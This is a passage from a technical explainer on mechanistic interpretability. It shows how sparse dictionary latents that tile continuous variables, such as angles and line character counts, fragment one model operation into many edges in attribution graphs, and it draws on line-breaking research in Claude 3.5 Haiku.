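# How splitting a continuous variable across many latents hides computation in attribution graphs

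## What does an attribution graph show, and what does it mean for latents to tile a variable?

An attribution graph shows how a language model arrived at one output on one prompt. Its nodes are small units of internal activity, most of which a researcher can hope to name, and its edges show how much each unit contributed to the next. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out from a neural network's internals what computation it performs. Many of the best-known graphs deal with words, places and topics, where a unit is either relevant or it isn't. Quantities are more awkward because the tools used to build the graph tend to split a quantity, such as a year or a character count, into ranges with separate units for each. A single arithmetic step can then look like a long list of separate rules.

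### The parts of a transformer

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each containing attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention heads move information between tokens. A head's QK circuit determines how much it takes from each earlier position, and its OV circuit determines what it copies from there. The MLP works on each position separately, passing the vector through many neurons that respond nonlinearly.

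The attention heads and MLPs add their outputs to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the token embedding and all the head and MLP outputs so far. Researchers call this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

Because a later component responds to a sum, we can ask how much of its response came from each term. This is easy to answer for attention heads once we know where they attend. It is harder for MLPs, partly because they are nonlinear and partly because a typical neuron responds to many unrelated things.

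### Sparse dictionaries

A sparse dictionary is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first, in order to re-express them in units that are easier to name. The oldest kind in use on language models is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, which accompanies a large open set of dictionaries for Google's Gemma 3 models, define it by two equations:

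f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Here x is an activation vector, f is a list of latent activations (with many more entries than x), and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Each latent corresponds to one entry of f, one row of W_enc (its encoder vector) and one column of W_dec (its decoder vector). The latent's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with x, plus a bias. The function σ sets preactivations to zero unless they are high enough. In the common JumpReLU version, each latent has its own learned threshold, and σ leaves any preactivation above it unchanged. The latent then adds its decoder vector, scaled by the resulting activation, to the reconstruction. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises activity, so only a small fraction of the latents are active on any one token.

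Many papers say "feature" where this report says "latent". McDougall and colleagues prefer "latent" because it distinguishes the learned unit from the concept it supposedly represents. The distinction matters here because much of the argument depends on whether ten latents represent ten things or one.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) pointed out in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE describes a state of the model but not how the model computes the next one. An SAE latent before an MLP affects a latent after it through many neurons whose response depends on the input, so a connection measured on one prompt may not hold on the next. For example, if a latent for Polish surnames drives a later latent on one input, the measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would drive it too. Their remedy was the transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but is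 trained to approximate the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can then stand in for the MLP, and the direct connection between two transcoder latents in different layers becomes a fixed number that doesn't depend on the input.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to the cross-layer transcoder (CLT). A CLT latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. This makes circuits much shorter. With one transcoder per layer, a prompt asking for the country that goes with Copenhagen produced a seven-step path of only Copenhagen latents, each activating the next. The CLT collapsed them into latents at layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the CLT graph also omits an interaction found in the longer graph, where the Copenhagen latents activated a Denmark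 latent and the two sets then reinforced each other. If the original model does work that way, the CLT graph is less accurate than the longer one.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced a related method, the crosscoder, which takes in and reconstructs the activations of several layers at once. In its "weakly causal" variant, each latent takes its input from a single layer and helps reconstruct that layer and the later ones.

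### From dictionary to graph

To build a graph, a researcher first replaces every MLP with its transcoder, producing the replacement model. By itself, this model only roughly reproduces the original. With the largest CLT that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer research model, the replacement model's top next token matched the original's on about half of the test prompts, after they had removed the easy ones.

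The local replacement model includes two corrections for the prompt under study. It adds back, as a constant, the difference between each MLP's actual output and the transcoder's reconstruction. It also freezes the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators (the numbers by which the model rescales the residual stream before each sublayer) at their values on that prompt. With these corrections, it reproduces the original model's activations and logits exactly. More importantly, everything between one latent's activation and another latent's preactivation is now linear.

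The nodes of the graph are the active latents, the token embeddings, the reconstruction errors and the output logits. The edge from a source latent s to a target t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source on this prompt. The weight w(s→t) comes from following the source's decoder vectors along every linear route to the target, whether straight through the residual stream or by way of the OV circuits of the frozen heads, and taking the dot product with the target's encoder vector. Because the routes are linear, the incoming edges of a latent sum to its preactivation. Take three sources with activations 2, 1 and 4 and weights 0.5, 1.5 and −0.25. The edges are 1, 1.5 and −1, the preactivation is 1.5, and if the target's threshold is 1 then the target is active at 1.5. An inactive source has a(s) = 0 and contributes nothing, however large its weight.

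The part of the weight that runs directly through the residual stream, called the virtual weight, does not depend on the prompt. For ordinary transcoders, it is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. For a CLT, one first sums the decoder vectors that the source writes to the layers in between. Dunefsky and colleagues saw this factorisation as the main attraction of transcoders, because the activation measures how much the source matters on this input, while the virtual weight describes the connection in general.

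One mostly can't work out how a model's latents interact from the virtual weights alone, without looking at prompts. Millions of latents share a residual stream with far fewer dimensions, so almost any two of them have some virtual weight between them, whether or not the connection is useful. When Ameisen and colleagues checked a sample of connections against about 150 million tokens, a substantial share of even the largest positive weights joined latents that were never active together. They call this interference. To work around it, they restrict attention to latents that are active on a narrow family of prompts, or weight each connection by how often its two latents are active at the same time.

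Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph shows what a head copied but not why the head attended where it did. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after a second "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but it omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed the head there. A model can also compare two quantities when computing where to attend, and the graph would omit that comparison too.

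The other gap is that exact agreement with the original model on the unmodified prompt doesn't show that the two systems reach the answer in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues call agreement in the steps "mechanistic faithfulness", and they test for it by perturbing both systems in the same way and comparing the effects. One layer after the perturbation, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the discrepancies compounded significantly over further layers.

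### How large the graphs are, and what pruning costs

With something like a hundred latents active per token, and edges possible between most pairs of them, the number of edges can run into the millions even on a short prompt. Nobody reads that. The standard treatment is to score each node by its influence on the output along all paths, direct and indirect. One takes the absolute values of the edges, scales them so that the inputs of every node sum to 1, and calls the resulting matrix A. The total influence over paths of every length is then

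B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, Ameisen and colleagues keep the top nodes that together account for about 80% of the influence on the logits, then the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses the same thresholds, but limits the calculation from the start to the 7,500 most influential latents to save memory.

This kind of pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges, and reduces the behaviour explained by roughly 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. On one prompt where the model had to complete an acronym, stricter thresholds produced smaller but less complete graphs: a lenient threshold left 236 nodes with a completeness score of 0.87, the default left 55 nodes with a score of 0.70, and a strict one left 27 nodes with a score of 0.58.

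Completeness is the average share of a node's input that comes from nodes other than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The stricter replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths with no error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports 0.902 for completeness and 0.617 for replacement on unpruned graphs with 360 active latents per token, the best scores among the four designs it compared. So even in these graphs, about 38% of the influence passes through at least one error node, which nobody can interpret.

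Even the pruned graphs are too large to take in, so analysts usually merge similar latents by hand into groups, or supernodes. Tiling is much of the reason there are so many similar latents for a quantity.

### Tiling

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The prediction depends partly on the line character count, which is the number of characters since the last line break, including those of the current token. The attribution graph for one prompt included two latents that were active on the word "called". One seemed to respond to counts of 35 to 55, and the other to counts of 45 to 65.

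To find similar latents, they sorted tokens by character count and averaged every latent's activation at each count. A plot of a latent's average activation against a variable's value is called a tuning curve, a term from neuroscience, where it describes a single nerve cell's response. Ten latents had smooth tuning curves that varied strongly with the count. Each was active over a limited range of counts, which overlapped with the next latent's range.

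None of the ten latents holds the count by itself, so one has to look at which are active and how strongly. The first of the two latents on "called" should be stronger when the count is around 40 and the second when it is around 60, with the balance shifting gradually in between.

That gradual shift suggested that the latents were approximating something continuous. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream separately for each count, the averages traced out a smooth, twisting curve. A curve or surface along which the activations move as a continuous variable changes is called a feature manifold. One number locates a point on this curve, although the curve bends through several dimensions. They argue that a separate dimension for every count would be wasteful and that a single straight line would not be expressive enough. The latents' decoder vectors lie near the curve at intervals.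 Two or three neighbouring latents are active at a time, and mixtures of their vectors approximate the points in between.

Latents tile a feature manifold when many of them cover it together, each active over a limited range that overlaps its neighbours' ranges. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope", and say that whether real activations meet the strict mathematical definition is an open problem. Here we only need a curve on which nearby values have nearby activations.

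Tiling is easy to confuse with feature splitting, in which a dictionary divides a category into subtypes and gives them separate latents. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. Each candidate covered only some of the prompts, perhaps because each stands for a different sort of context in which "during" comes next. These subtypes have no particular order, whereas the ten character-count latents are ordered by count. If the labels of the character-count latents were shuffled, we could no longer tell which counts are adjacent, or recognise an operation that depends on this, such as adding 5. Tiling and feature splitting can also occur together, as when some of the character-count latents split further by line width.

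Tiling also occurs outside line breaking. Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on one layer of Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, and plotted tuning curves for years. The latents again had smooth, localised and overlapping responses, but in most of the dictionaries some latents responded to the last digit and became active once every ten years, while others represented the decade. A tile can therefore be a scattered set of values as well as a single range. The dictionaries also contained considerable redundancy, so "tiling" does not imply that latents divide a variable into equal, separate pieces.

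Sparsity allows tiling because the penalty applies only to latents that are active at a given moment, so a dictionary can contain dozens of narrow latents for one variable as long as only a few are active at once. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, demonstrated this with toy data. A feature that is either present or absent needs only one latent. But when the data were points on a circle, their SAEs kept lowering the training loss slightly by covering the circle with more latents, each active on a shorter arc, until the gains ran out at dozens of latents. When the points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile. Michaud and colleagues leave open which case real activations resemble more.

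These two studies concern SAEs, but attribution graphs usually use transcoders, which seem to have the same problem. In a joint review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures in the model's activations, because the training objective encourages them to preserve information but not geometry.

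When latents tile the character count, an attribution graph need not have a node for the count itself. It may have one node for counts around 45 and another for counts around 55, each with its own encoder, decoder and edges, and it will have different nodes on a prompt with a longer line. Yet the model may well be applying a single operation to the whole variable, such as comparing it with the line width.

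## Why does one rotation or comparison turn into so many edges?

As a simplified example, suppose a model stores an angle θ as the point (cos θ, sin θ) on a circle, in one plane of its residual stream. An MLP reads the point, rotates it by 30 degrees and writes the result into a second plane, where later layers use it. A 2-by-2 matrix describes the whole operation, and its only free parameter is the angle of rotation.

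### A rotation through twelve tiles

We now replace the MLP with a transcoder whose twelve latents, numbered 0 to 11, tile the circle. Latent i responds most strongly when θ is 30i degrees, so its encoder vector points at 30i degrees in the first plane. Its decoder vector has to write the rotated point, so it points at 30i + 30 degrees in the second plane. A later transcoder tiles the second plane with another twelve latents, where latent j has an encoder vector at 30j degrees. All these vectors have length 1. Twelve is an ordinary number of tiles, since the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained on a circle had 4, 8 and 24 latents.

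Because these vectors have length 1, the virtual weight from latent i to latent j is just the cosine of the angle between the decoder vector of i and the encoder vector of j:

w(i→j) = cos(30(j − i − 1)°)

Here are the weights from three of the twelve source latents, with each latent labelled by its preferred angle:

| Source | 0° | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° | 210° | 240° | 270° | 300° | 330° |
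|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| 90° | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −1 | −0.87 |

Every row has ten nonzero weights, five positive and five negative. Across the full table, 120 of the 144 weights are nonzero, so a single rotation becomes 120 connections.

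These connections are far from independent, however. The standard formula for the cosine of a difference gives

w(i→j) = cos(30i°) · cos(30(j − 1)°) + sin(30i°) · sin(30(j − 1)°)

Each term multiplies a number that depends only on the source by a number that depends only on the target. The matrix is the sum of two such terms, so its rank is at most 2, meaning every row is a combination of the same two patterns. Its singular values, which measure the strength of each pattern, are 6, 6 and then ten zeros. If the tiles are evenly spaced, the angle of rotation determines all 144 entries. A table of twelve unrelated rules would usually have a much higher rank. For instance, if each source latent were connected only to the next target latent, the rank would be 12.

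### What one prompt shows

An attribution graph contains only active latents, so how much of this table appears in it depends on the activation threshold. If a latent is active when its preactivation is at least 0.71 (roughly the cosine of 45 degrees), three latents are active in each copy at almost any angle.

Take a prompt on which θ is 60 degrees. The source latents at 30, 60 and 90 degrees are active, with activations of 0.87, 1 and 0.87. After the rotation, the target latents at 60, 90 and 120 degrees are active. The graph therefore has nine edges, all of them positive. The three that lead to the target at 90 degrees have strengths of 0.75, 1 and 0.75. (They add up to 2.5 where the correct preactivation is 1, so a trained transcoder would use shorter decoder vectors, of length 0.4. This rescales all the weights equally and leaves the pattern alone.)

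Nine edges are easy to read, and they suggest that angles around 60 degrees activate angles around 90. On a prompt where θ is 150 degrees, the graph is just as easy to read, but it shares no latents with the first one. Its sources are at 120, 150 and 180 degrees, and its targets are at 150, 180 and 210. Someone who compares the two graphs sees two rules. They can tell that the rules are the same only if the labels give each latent's range precisely enough to show the same 30-degree offset in both graphs.

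Over all possible prompts, each source latent is active at the same time as five targets: the one 30 degrees ahead of it and the two on each side of that one. This makes 60 edges, which are exactly the positive weights in the table. The 60 negative weights never appear in any graph, because the latents they connect are never active together. They are visible only in the virtual weights themselves.

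A larger dictionary widens the gap between the number of edges in one graph and the number across all graphs. With 24 latents per copy, each active over half as wide an arc, three are still active at a time and a graph still has nine edges, but the same rotation now takes 120 different edges over all prompts and 576 virtual weights. A researcher who looked only at single graphs would not see this increase.

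A small change in the variable can also change which latents are active. At 14.7 degrees, the active source latents are those at 330, 0 and 30 degrees. At 15.3 degrees, the latent at 60 has replaced the one at 330. If we reconstruct the angle from the active latents alone, the result jumps from 3 degrees to 27, although θ has moved by only 0.6. A trained dictionary should do better than this crude one, but any dictionary with a hard cutoff has such jumps.

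Swaps between latents are common in practice. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, studied SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring latents, on small open Pythia models. In five pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers, setting one active latent to zero changed which latents the next SAE kept in 74% to 89% of cases. The latents that entered or left accounted for most of the change in activations. An ordinary attribution graph leaves out these swaps because it holds the set of active latents fixed. Li built a graph that recalculates the set after each intervention, and on one pair of SAEs this cut the median error in the predicted activations from 0.739 to 0.121 (predicting no change would score 1). But the new graph was worse than the ordinary one at predicting how the model's output would change on a grammar task, because the swaps implied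 a larger change than the model actually made. The jump from 3 degrees to 27 is an example of the same effect. Which tiles are active depends partly on where the cutoff happens to fall, so we shouldn't read much into a node's disappearance between two similar prompts.

### Duplicates multiply the edges

Real dictionaries often contain several latents for the same thing, each tied to a different context. In the acronym example from Ameisen and colleagues, three latents were active on the word "Digital", each for different cases and contexts of the word. All three had positive edges to the same later latents, although all that mattered on that prompt was that the word starts with D.

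Duplicating latents multiplies the number of edges that tiling already creates. If every tile in the example has two latents that are active together, six sources connect to six targets, and the graph has 36 edges instead of nine. The full table grows from 144 weights to 576, but its rank is still 2 if the duplicates have the same encoder and decoder vectors, because duplication then only repeats rows and columns.

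If the context decides which duplicate is active, the graph still has nine edges, but the same angle can produce entirely different nodes in two documents. The character-count latents that split by line width may behave this way. To show that two such graphs describe the same computation, an analyst would have to match the latents by hand, which Ameisen and colleagues mention as an obstacle to studying how well a mechanism generalises across prompts.

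### Comparing two variables

Rotating an angle involves one variable, but many tasks need a model to compare two. A latent that replaces part of an MLP can't do this in one step, because its preactivation only adds up its inputs (a limit that reappears in addition, as the "parallelogram constraint"). An attention head can, because its score multiplies information at the current token by information at an earlier one. Before the softmax, the function that turns a head's scores into shares of attention, the score is

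s = x_qᵀ · W_QK · x_k

where x_q is the residual stream at the current token (the query side), x_k is the residual stream at the earlier token (the key side), and W_QK is a fixed matrix. Such an expression is called a bilinear form: it is linear in x_q if we hold x_k fixed, and the other way round.

Suppose that the current token carries an angle α, the earlier token carries an angle β, and W_QK has the effect of rotating the first by 30 degrees before taking the dot product with the second. Then

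s = cos(β − α − 30°)

The score is highest when β is 30 degrees ahead of α. The head compares the two continuous variables with one rotation and one dot product, whatever the value of α. Some heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku compare character counts with line widths in a similar way.

If an SAE tiles both angles, we can write x_q as a sum of decoder vectors dᵢ with activations aᵢ, and x_k as a sum of decoder vectors dⱼ with activations bⱼ. Multiplying out the score gives

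s = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (dᵢᵀ · W_QK · dⱼ) = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ cos(30(j − i − 1)°)

This is the same 12-by-12 table as before, except that each entry now belongs to a pair of latents on different tokens. When α is 60 degrees and β is 90, three latents are active on each token, so nine pairs contribute to the score. The largest contribution, from the latents at 60 and 90 degrees, is 16% of the score, so an analyst who labels only that pair has described a small part of the comparison.

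The negative weights also matter here, unlike in the MLP example, where the source angle determined the target angle, so latents on opposite sides of the circle were never active together. Here α and β vary independently, so every pair of tiles occurs on some prompt. The 60 negative weights lower the score for angles that don't match. In total, this single comparison involves 120 pairs of latents.

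### Why the standard graph leaves the comparison out

A standard attribution graph shows none of these pairs, because the method freezes the attention patterns to keep the edges linear. Attention patterns are nonlinear because each score multiplies two sets of activations, and the softmax then normalizes the scores across positions. A rotation that appears as nine edges when an MLP performs it therefore has no edges when a QK circuit performs it.

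In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked what year the Second World War ended and chooses option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. The graph traces the answer back to the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show how the model knew that B was correct, which is the interesting part. The usual check on a graph, a perturbation experiment, would not reveal the omission either, because Ameisen and colleagues held the attention patterns fixed in those experiments, as they did in the graph.

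Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supply the missing part with a method called QK attribution. They train SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and write each side of the attention score as a sum of latents, a bias and a reconstruction error. Then they multiply out the score, as in the example above, and list the resulting terms, which add up to it exactly, by size. On the question about the war, the heads that mattered were responding to "correct answer" latents on the tokens of option B. Part of this response came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in general, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

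On the prompt about Aunt Sally, the expansion pointed to latents for the names of aunts and uncles. When these latents were removed from the key side of the relevant heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads), the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunts' names instead. This causal test is good evidence that a listed match between two categories can correspond to something the model uses. A match between two ranges of a continuous variable is harder to interpret. In the line-breaking work, the top pair was a latent for previous lines of 40 to 60 characters and a latent for current counts of 35 to 50. This pair alone doesn't show whether the head had a special rule for lines of that length or a general way of comparing lengths.

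QK attribution also requires establishing which heads carried each edge. This is difficult in a transcoder graph because the number of possible chains of heads between two latents grows exponentially with the number of layers between them. The SAEs at every layer limit each chain to one head, but edges through the MLPs are then no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study. The expansion also explains the score at only one position, while the attention pattern depends on the scores at all the others too. Kamath and colleagues can compute those other scores but have no automatic way to pick out the important ones.

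The biggest problem is the number of pairs. If 100 latents are active on each of two tokens, there are 10,000 pairs to consider for a single head. A prompt-independent analysis has even more, because it covers every latent in the dictionary. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the score between every pair of latents as a matrix for each head, and for a dictionary of 16,384 latents, each matrix has about 268 million entries. Ameisen and colleagues had anticipated this "quadratic explosion in complexity".

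Changing the model can reduce the work. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), further training makes most of the attention zero. Accounting for 90% of the attribution behind a graph's edges took on average 16.1 times fewer query–key pairs in the sparse model than in ordinary GPT-2, and 3.4 times fewer heads. But these are pairs of tokens, so the pairs of latents still multiply wherever the model compares a tiled variable on one token with a tiled variable on another.

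*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the query-key space into a few interpretable low-rank components. This suits the circle example better, because the whole comparison takes place in one plane, and an analyst who found that plane would not need the list of pairs.

Low rank alone doesn't show that the model is rotating anything, though. Given a text about Aunt Mary Sue that breaks off after a second "Aunt Mary", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate matches behind the attention here, one between latents related to "Mary" and another between latents for the names of aunts and uncles, with little interaction across the two. They concluded that the matrix of contributions had a rank of at least 2. This matrix has two blocks, one for each match, and the latents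 inside a block have no natural order. The circle's table also has rank 2, but its weights change smoothly from each latent to its neighbours.

### The diagonal band

This smooth change is visible only when the latents are sorted. A dictionary numbers its latents arbitrarily, so the circle's table looks like noise if its rows and columns follow that numbering. If we sort both sets of latents by preferred angle, the large positive weights form a diagonal band. The band's distance from the main diagonal is the rotation, which here is one tile, or 30 degrees. A rotation of 90 degrees would put the band three tiles away.

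The reason is that w(i→j) depends only on j − i, so moving both latents along by the same number of tiles leaves the weight unchanged. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, found this regularity in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The network has a family of neurons that detect curves, each at a different orientation, and the neurons in one layer feed similar families in the next. The matrix of weights between two families is hard to understand until it is arranged by orientation, which shows that each curve detector excites the later detector with the same orientation and inhibits the one with the opposite orientation. A family of colour detectors shows the same pattern when arranged by hue. Olah and colleagues compare this to a computer program containing many copies of one function, which a reader only has to understand once.

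The comparison with tiling is close but not exact. The vision model's curve detectors are neurons, so their repeated weights are part of the network and are how it performs the operation. In the circle example, the MLP contains one rotation, and the repetition comes from the latents that tile the circle. Those latents belong to a dictionary trained afterwards, and a different dictionary might have divided the same circle into 8 or 24 parts.

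The band is also less clean in real models than in the example, partly because tiles differ in width. The ten character-count latents that Gurnee and colleagues found cover wider ranges at higher counts. An operation that adds 5 to the count would move the band one tile away from the diagonal where neighbouring tiles are 5 characters apart, but only a quarter of a tile where they are 20 characters apart, which is hard to distinguish from no shift at all. Plotting the weights against the latents' preferred counts instead of their rank makes the offset constant again, although the band still widens.

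Reconstruction error leaves part of the operation out of the table. Even with shortened decoder vectors, the three active latents in the example reconstruct the point exactly only when the angle is at a tile centre, and the error grows towards the midpoint between two centres. At 14.7 degrees, the difference between the true point and the reconstructed one is about a fifth as long as the vector itself. In an attribution graph, an error node would carry this difference to the target latents. In a QK attribution, it would appear in terms that pair a latent on one token with the error on the other. The rotation applies to the error as much as to the latents, but an error node has no preferred angle to sort it by.

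### Interference weights

The most serious obstacle is interference. Because the latents share so few dimensions, large virtual weights can appear where the model has no use for a connection. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and compared two that started from different random seeds. The useful weights were large and positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. In a more realistic version of the experiment, the useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so an analyst couldn't separate them by discarding the small ones.

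In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) found clear cases of interference weights in a trained one-layer transformer. The model's 2.9 million parameters become about 331 million virtual weights when written out as connections between tokens, positions, latents and outputs. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to an output raises the score of "utions" as the next token, which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight has an effect, it makes the prediction worse.

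Interference can also have a regular shape. On the character-count curve, Gurnee and colleagues found that neighbouring decoder vectors are similar, more distant ones point in partly opposite directions, and still more distant ones are somewhat similar again. They call this "ringing" and show that it arises from packing a strongly curved line into a few dimensions. In a sorted table of weights, ringing produces faint extra stripes on both sides of the band, which a reader could mistake for a second operation with a different offset.

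Olah, Turner and Conerly say that the main reason for studying single prompts was to avoid interference. For a tiled variable, a single graph has little interference but covers too few tiles to show a band, while the full table of virtual weights contains the whole band with interference added to it.

The usual workaround discounts weights between latents that are rarely active together. In the circle example, it would remove the 60 negative weights without switching any latent in the second copy on or off. Turner and colleagues count any weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour as an interference weight, so these 60 qualify. But they are as much a part of the rotation as the positive weights are, and removing them raises the table's rank from 2 to 8. An analyst who removed them before checking the rank would conclude that the operation was much more complicated than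 it is. The band remains after they are removed, so it is safer to look for the band than for low rank.

Removing weights also shortens a description only so much. In the one-layer transformer, Turner and colleagues could delete the 70% of virtual weights with the least effect on the output, and the model's loss rose by only 0.01 nats (their unit of prediction error). But nearly half of a random sample of weights helped the model on average, which would leave tens of millions to interpret. They suspect that the problem lies in the choice of units, because a model can be dense in one set of units and sparse in another. This is true of the circle, where the rotation takes four numbers in the plane's own two coordinates but 60 weights in terms of tiles, all of which still contribute to the result after the cleaning.

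## What lay behind the attribution graph for line breaking?

The circle was a deliberately easy case, in which one plane held the whole variable and a single angle described the operation. The best-documented example in a real model is how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks. Gurnee and colleagues traced this process from the first tokens of a line to the final prediction, and described most of the steps both as connections between latents and as geometry.

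### The task

Old emails, source code and court rulings often have a maximum line width, and a new line begins wherever the next word would exceed it. A model that predicts such text has to predict the newlines too, but its input doesn't mark the margin or give the number of characters in each token.

The main example in the study is a three-line prompt, with lines limited to 50 characters, that breaks off after "element with atomic number 13, also called". The next word should be "aluminum", but the line already has 42 characters, and a space plus "aluminum" would bring it to 51. The correct next token is therefore a newline, and the model gives it a probability of 0.79. If the atomic number is 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits because it brings the line to 46 characters.

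The prompt doesn't state the limit. The first line has 49 characters, and adding the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the limit must lie between 49 and 52. The second line doesn't narrow this range. Gurnee and colleagues leave open how close the model comes to the best possible inference from such clues.

To take measurements across many documents, the researchers removed the newlines from a collection of prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters, in steps of 5. By the third line, Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

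### The steps in the graph

The latents in this study come from a weakly causal crosscoder that has 10 million of them. In the graph for the aluminum prompt, latents on the token "called" represent the current character count, and latents on the newline tokens represent the width of the line that just ended. Together they activate "boundary detecting" latents about a third of the way through the model. These respond to the number of characters remaining on the line, whatever the next word is.

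Meanwhile, other parts of the model determine the next word, and a "say aluminum" latent becomes active. The two paths meet late in the model at a "break predictor", the most influential latent in the graph. Its two largest inputs are the "say aluminum" latent and a boundary-detecting latent. The break predictor is active when the next word would exceed the limit, and it raises the score of the newline and lowers the score of "aluminum". Other latents, called "break suppressors", are active when the next word only just fits, and they lower the score of the newline.

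The graph shows that the model computes width and count first, then characters remaining, then the decision. It doesn't show what operation turns the width and count into the number of characters remaining.

### The count as a curve

Gurnee and colleagues measured the curve that the ten character-count latents approximate. They averaged the activations after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions accounted for 95% of the variance among the 150 averages. The curve looks like a helix along the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way along the next three.

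Rebuilding the residual stream from the ten latents alone gave averages that followed almost the same curve, with slight kinks near the latents' decoder vectors. Ten latents are therefore enough to describe 150 positions fairly well.

A linear probe (a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict a value) recovers the count after layer 1 with an R² of 0.985. This score shows that the count can be read linearly, but it doesn't establish that the count is represented as distance along a straight line. A helix climbs steadily along its axis, so a linear probe could read the count from its height too.

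The representation is also imprecise. Gurnee and colleagues trained 150 further probes, one for each count, and after layer 1 the probes' typical error was 5 characters. An error that large would be a serious problem when "aluminum" exceeds the limit by one character. In later layers, nearby counts are easier to tell apart.

Dictionaries of three different sizes produced latents with very similar ranges, including the gradual widening at higher counts, so the ten tiles are probably not an accident of the dictionary. Michaud and colleagues' SAEs, by contrast, divided a circle ever more finely as they grew. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the start of the line provides a natural anchor, which a circle lacks. The dictionaries did split some latents, but by line width rather than by count. Of three latents for counts of roughly 20 to 45, one was active at all widths, another preferred long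 lines, and the last preferred positions close to the limit. A stable set of tiles makes analysis easier, but it doesn't show that the model handles each tile separately.

Two experiments tested whether the model uses the curve. The first removed the subspace spanned by the leading directions from one early layer, with removal of a random subspace of the same size as the baseline. Removing the leading directions greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a newline and had little effect otherwise. Removing a subspace can also destroy unrelated information in it. Gurnee and colleagues consider this less of a problem here because the count subspace is active on almost every token, which leaves little room for other information.

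The second experiment changed the count to a chosen value. On the aluminum prompt, they subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for another count c:

a_new = a − μ_42 + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring early layers and on the last two tokens, setting the count on "also" six characters lower than on "called" to keep the two consistent. Changing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change the model's line-breaking behaviour.

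This is good evidence that the subspace holds the count the model acts on, but it doesn't favour a single operation over a set of separate rules. Moving the activation from the average for 42 to the average for 20 also switches off the latents for counts around 42 and switches on those for counts around 20, so a model with a rule for each range should respond the same way.

The curve doesn't seem to be limited to one proprietary model. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for it in four open models. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in one of those models, Llama-3.1-8B.

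### Why the curve ripples

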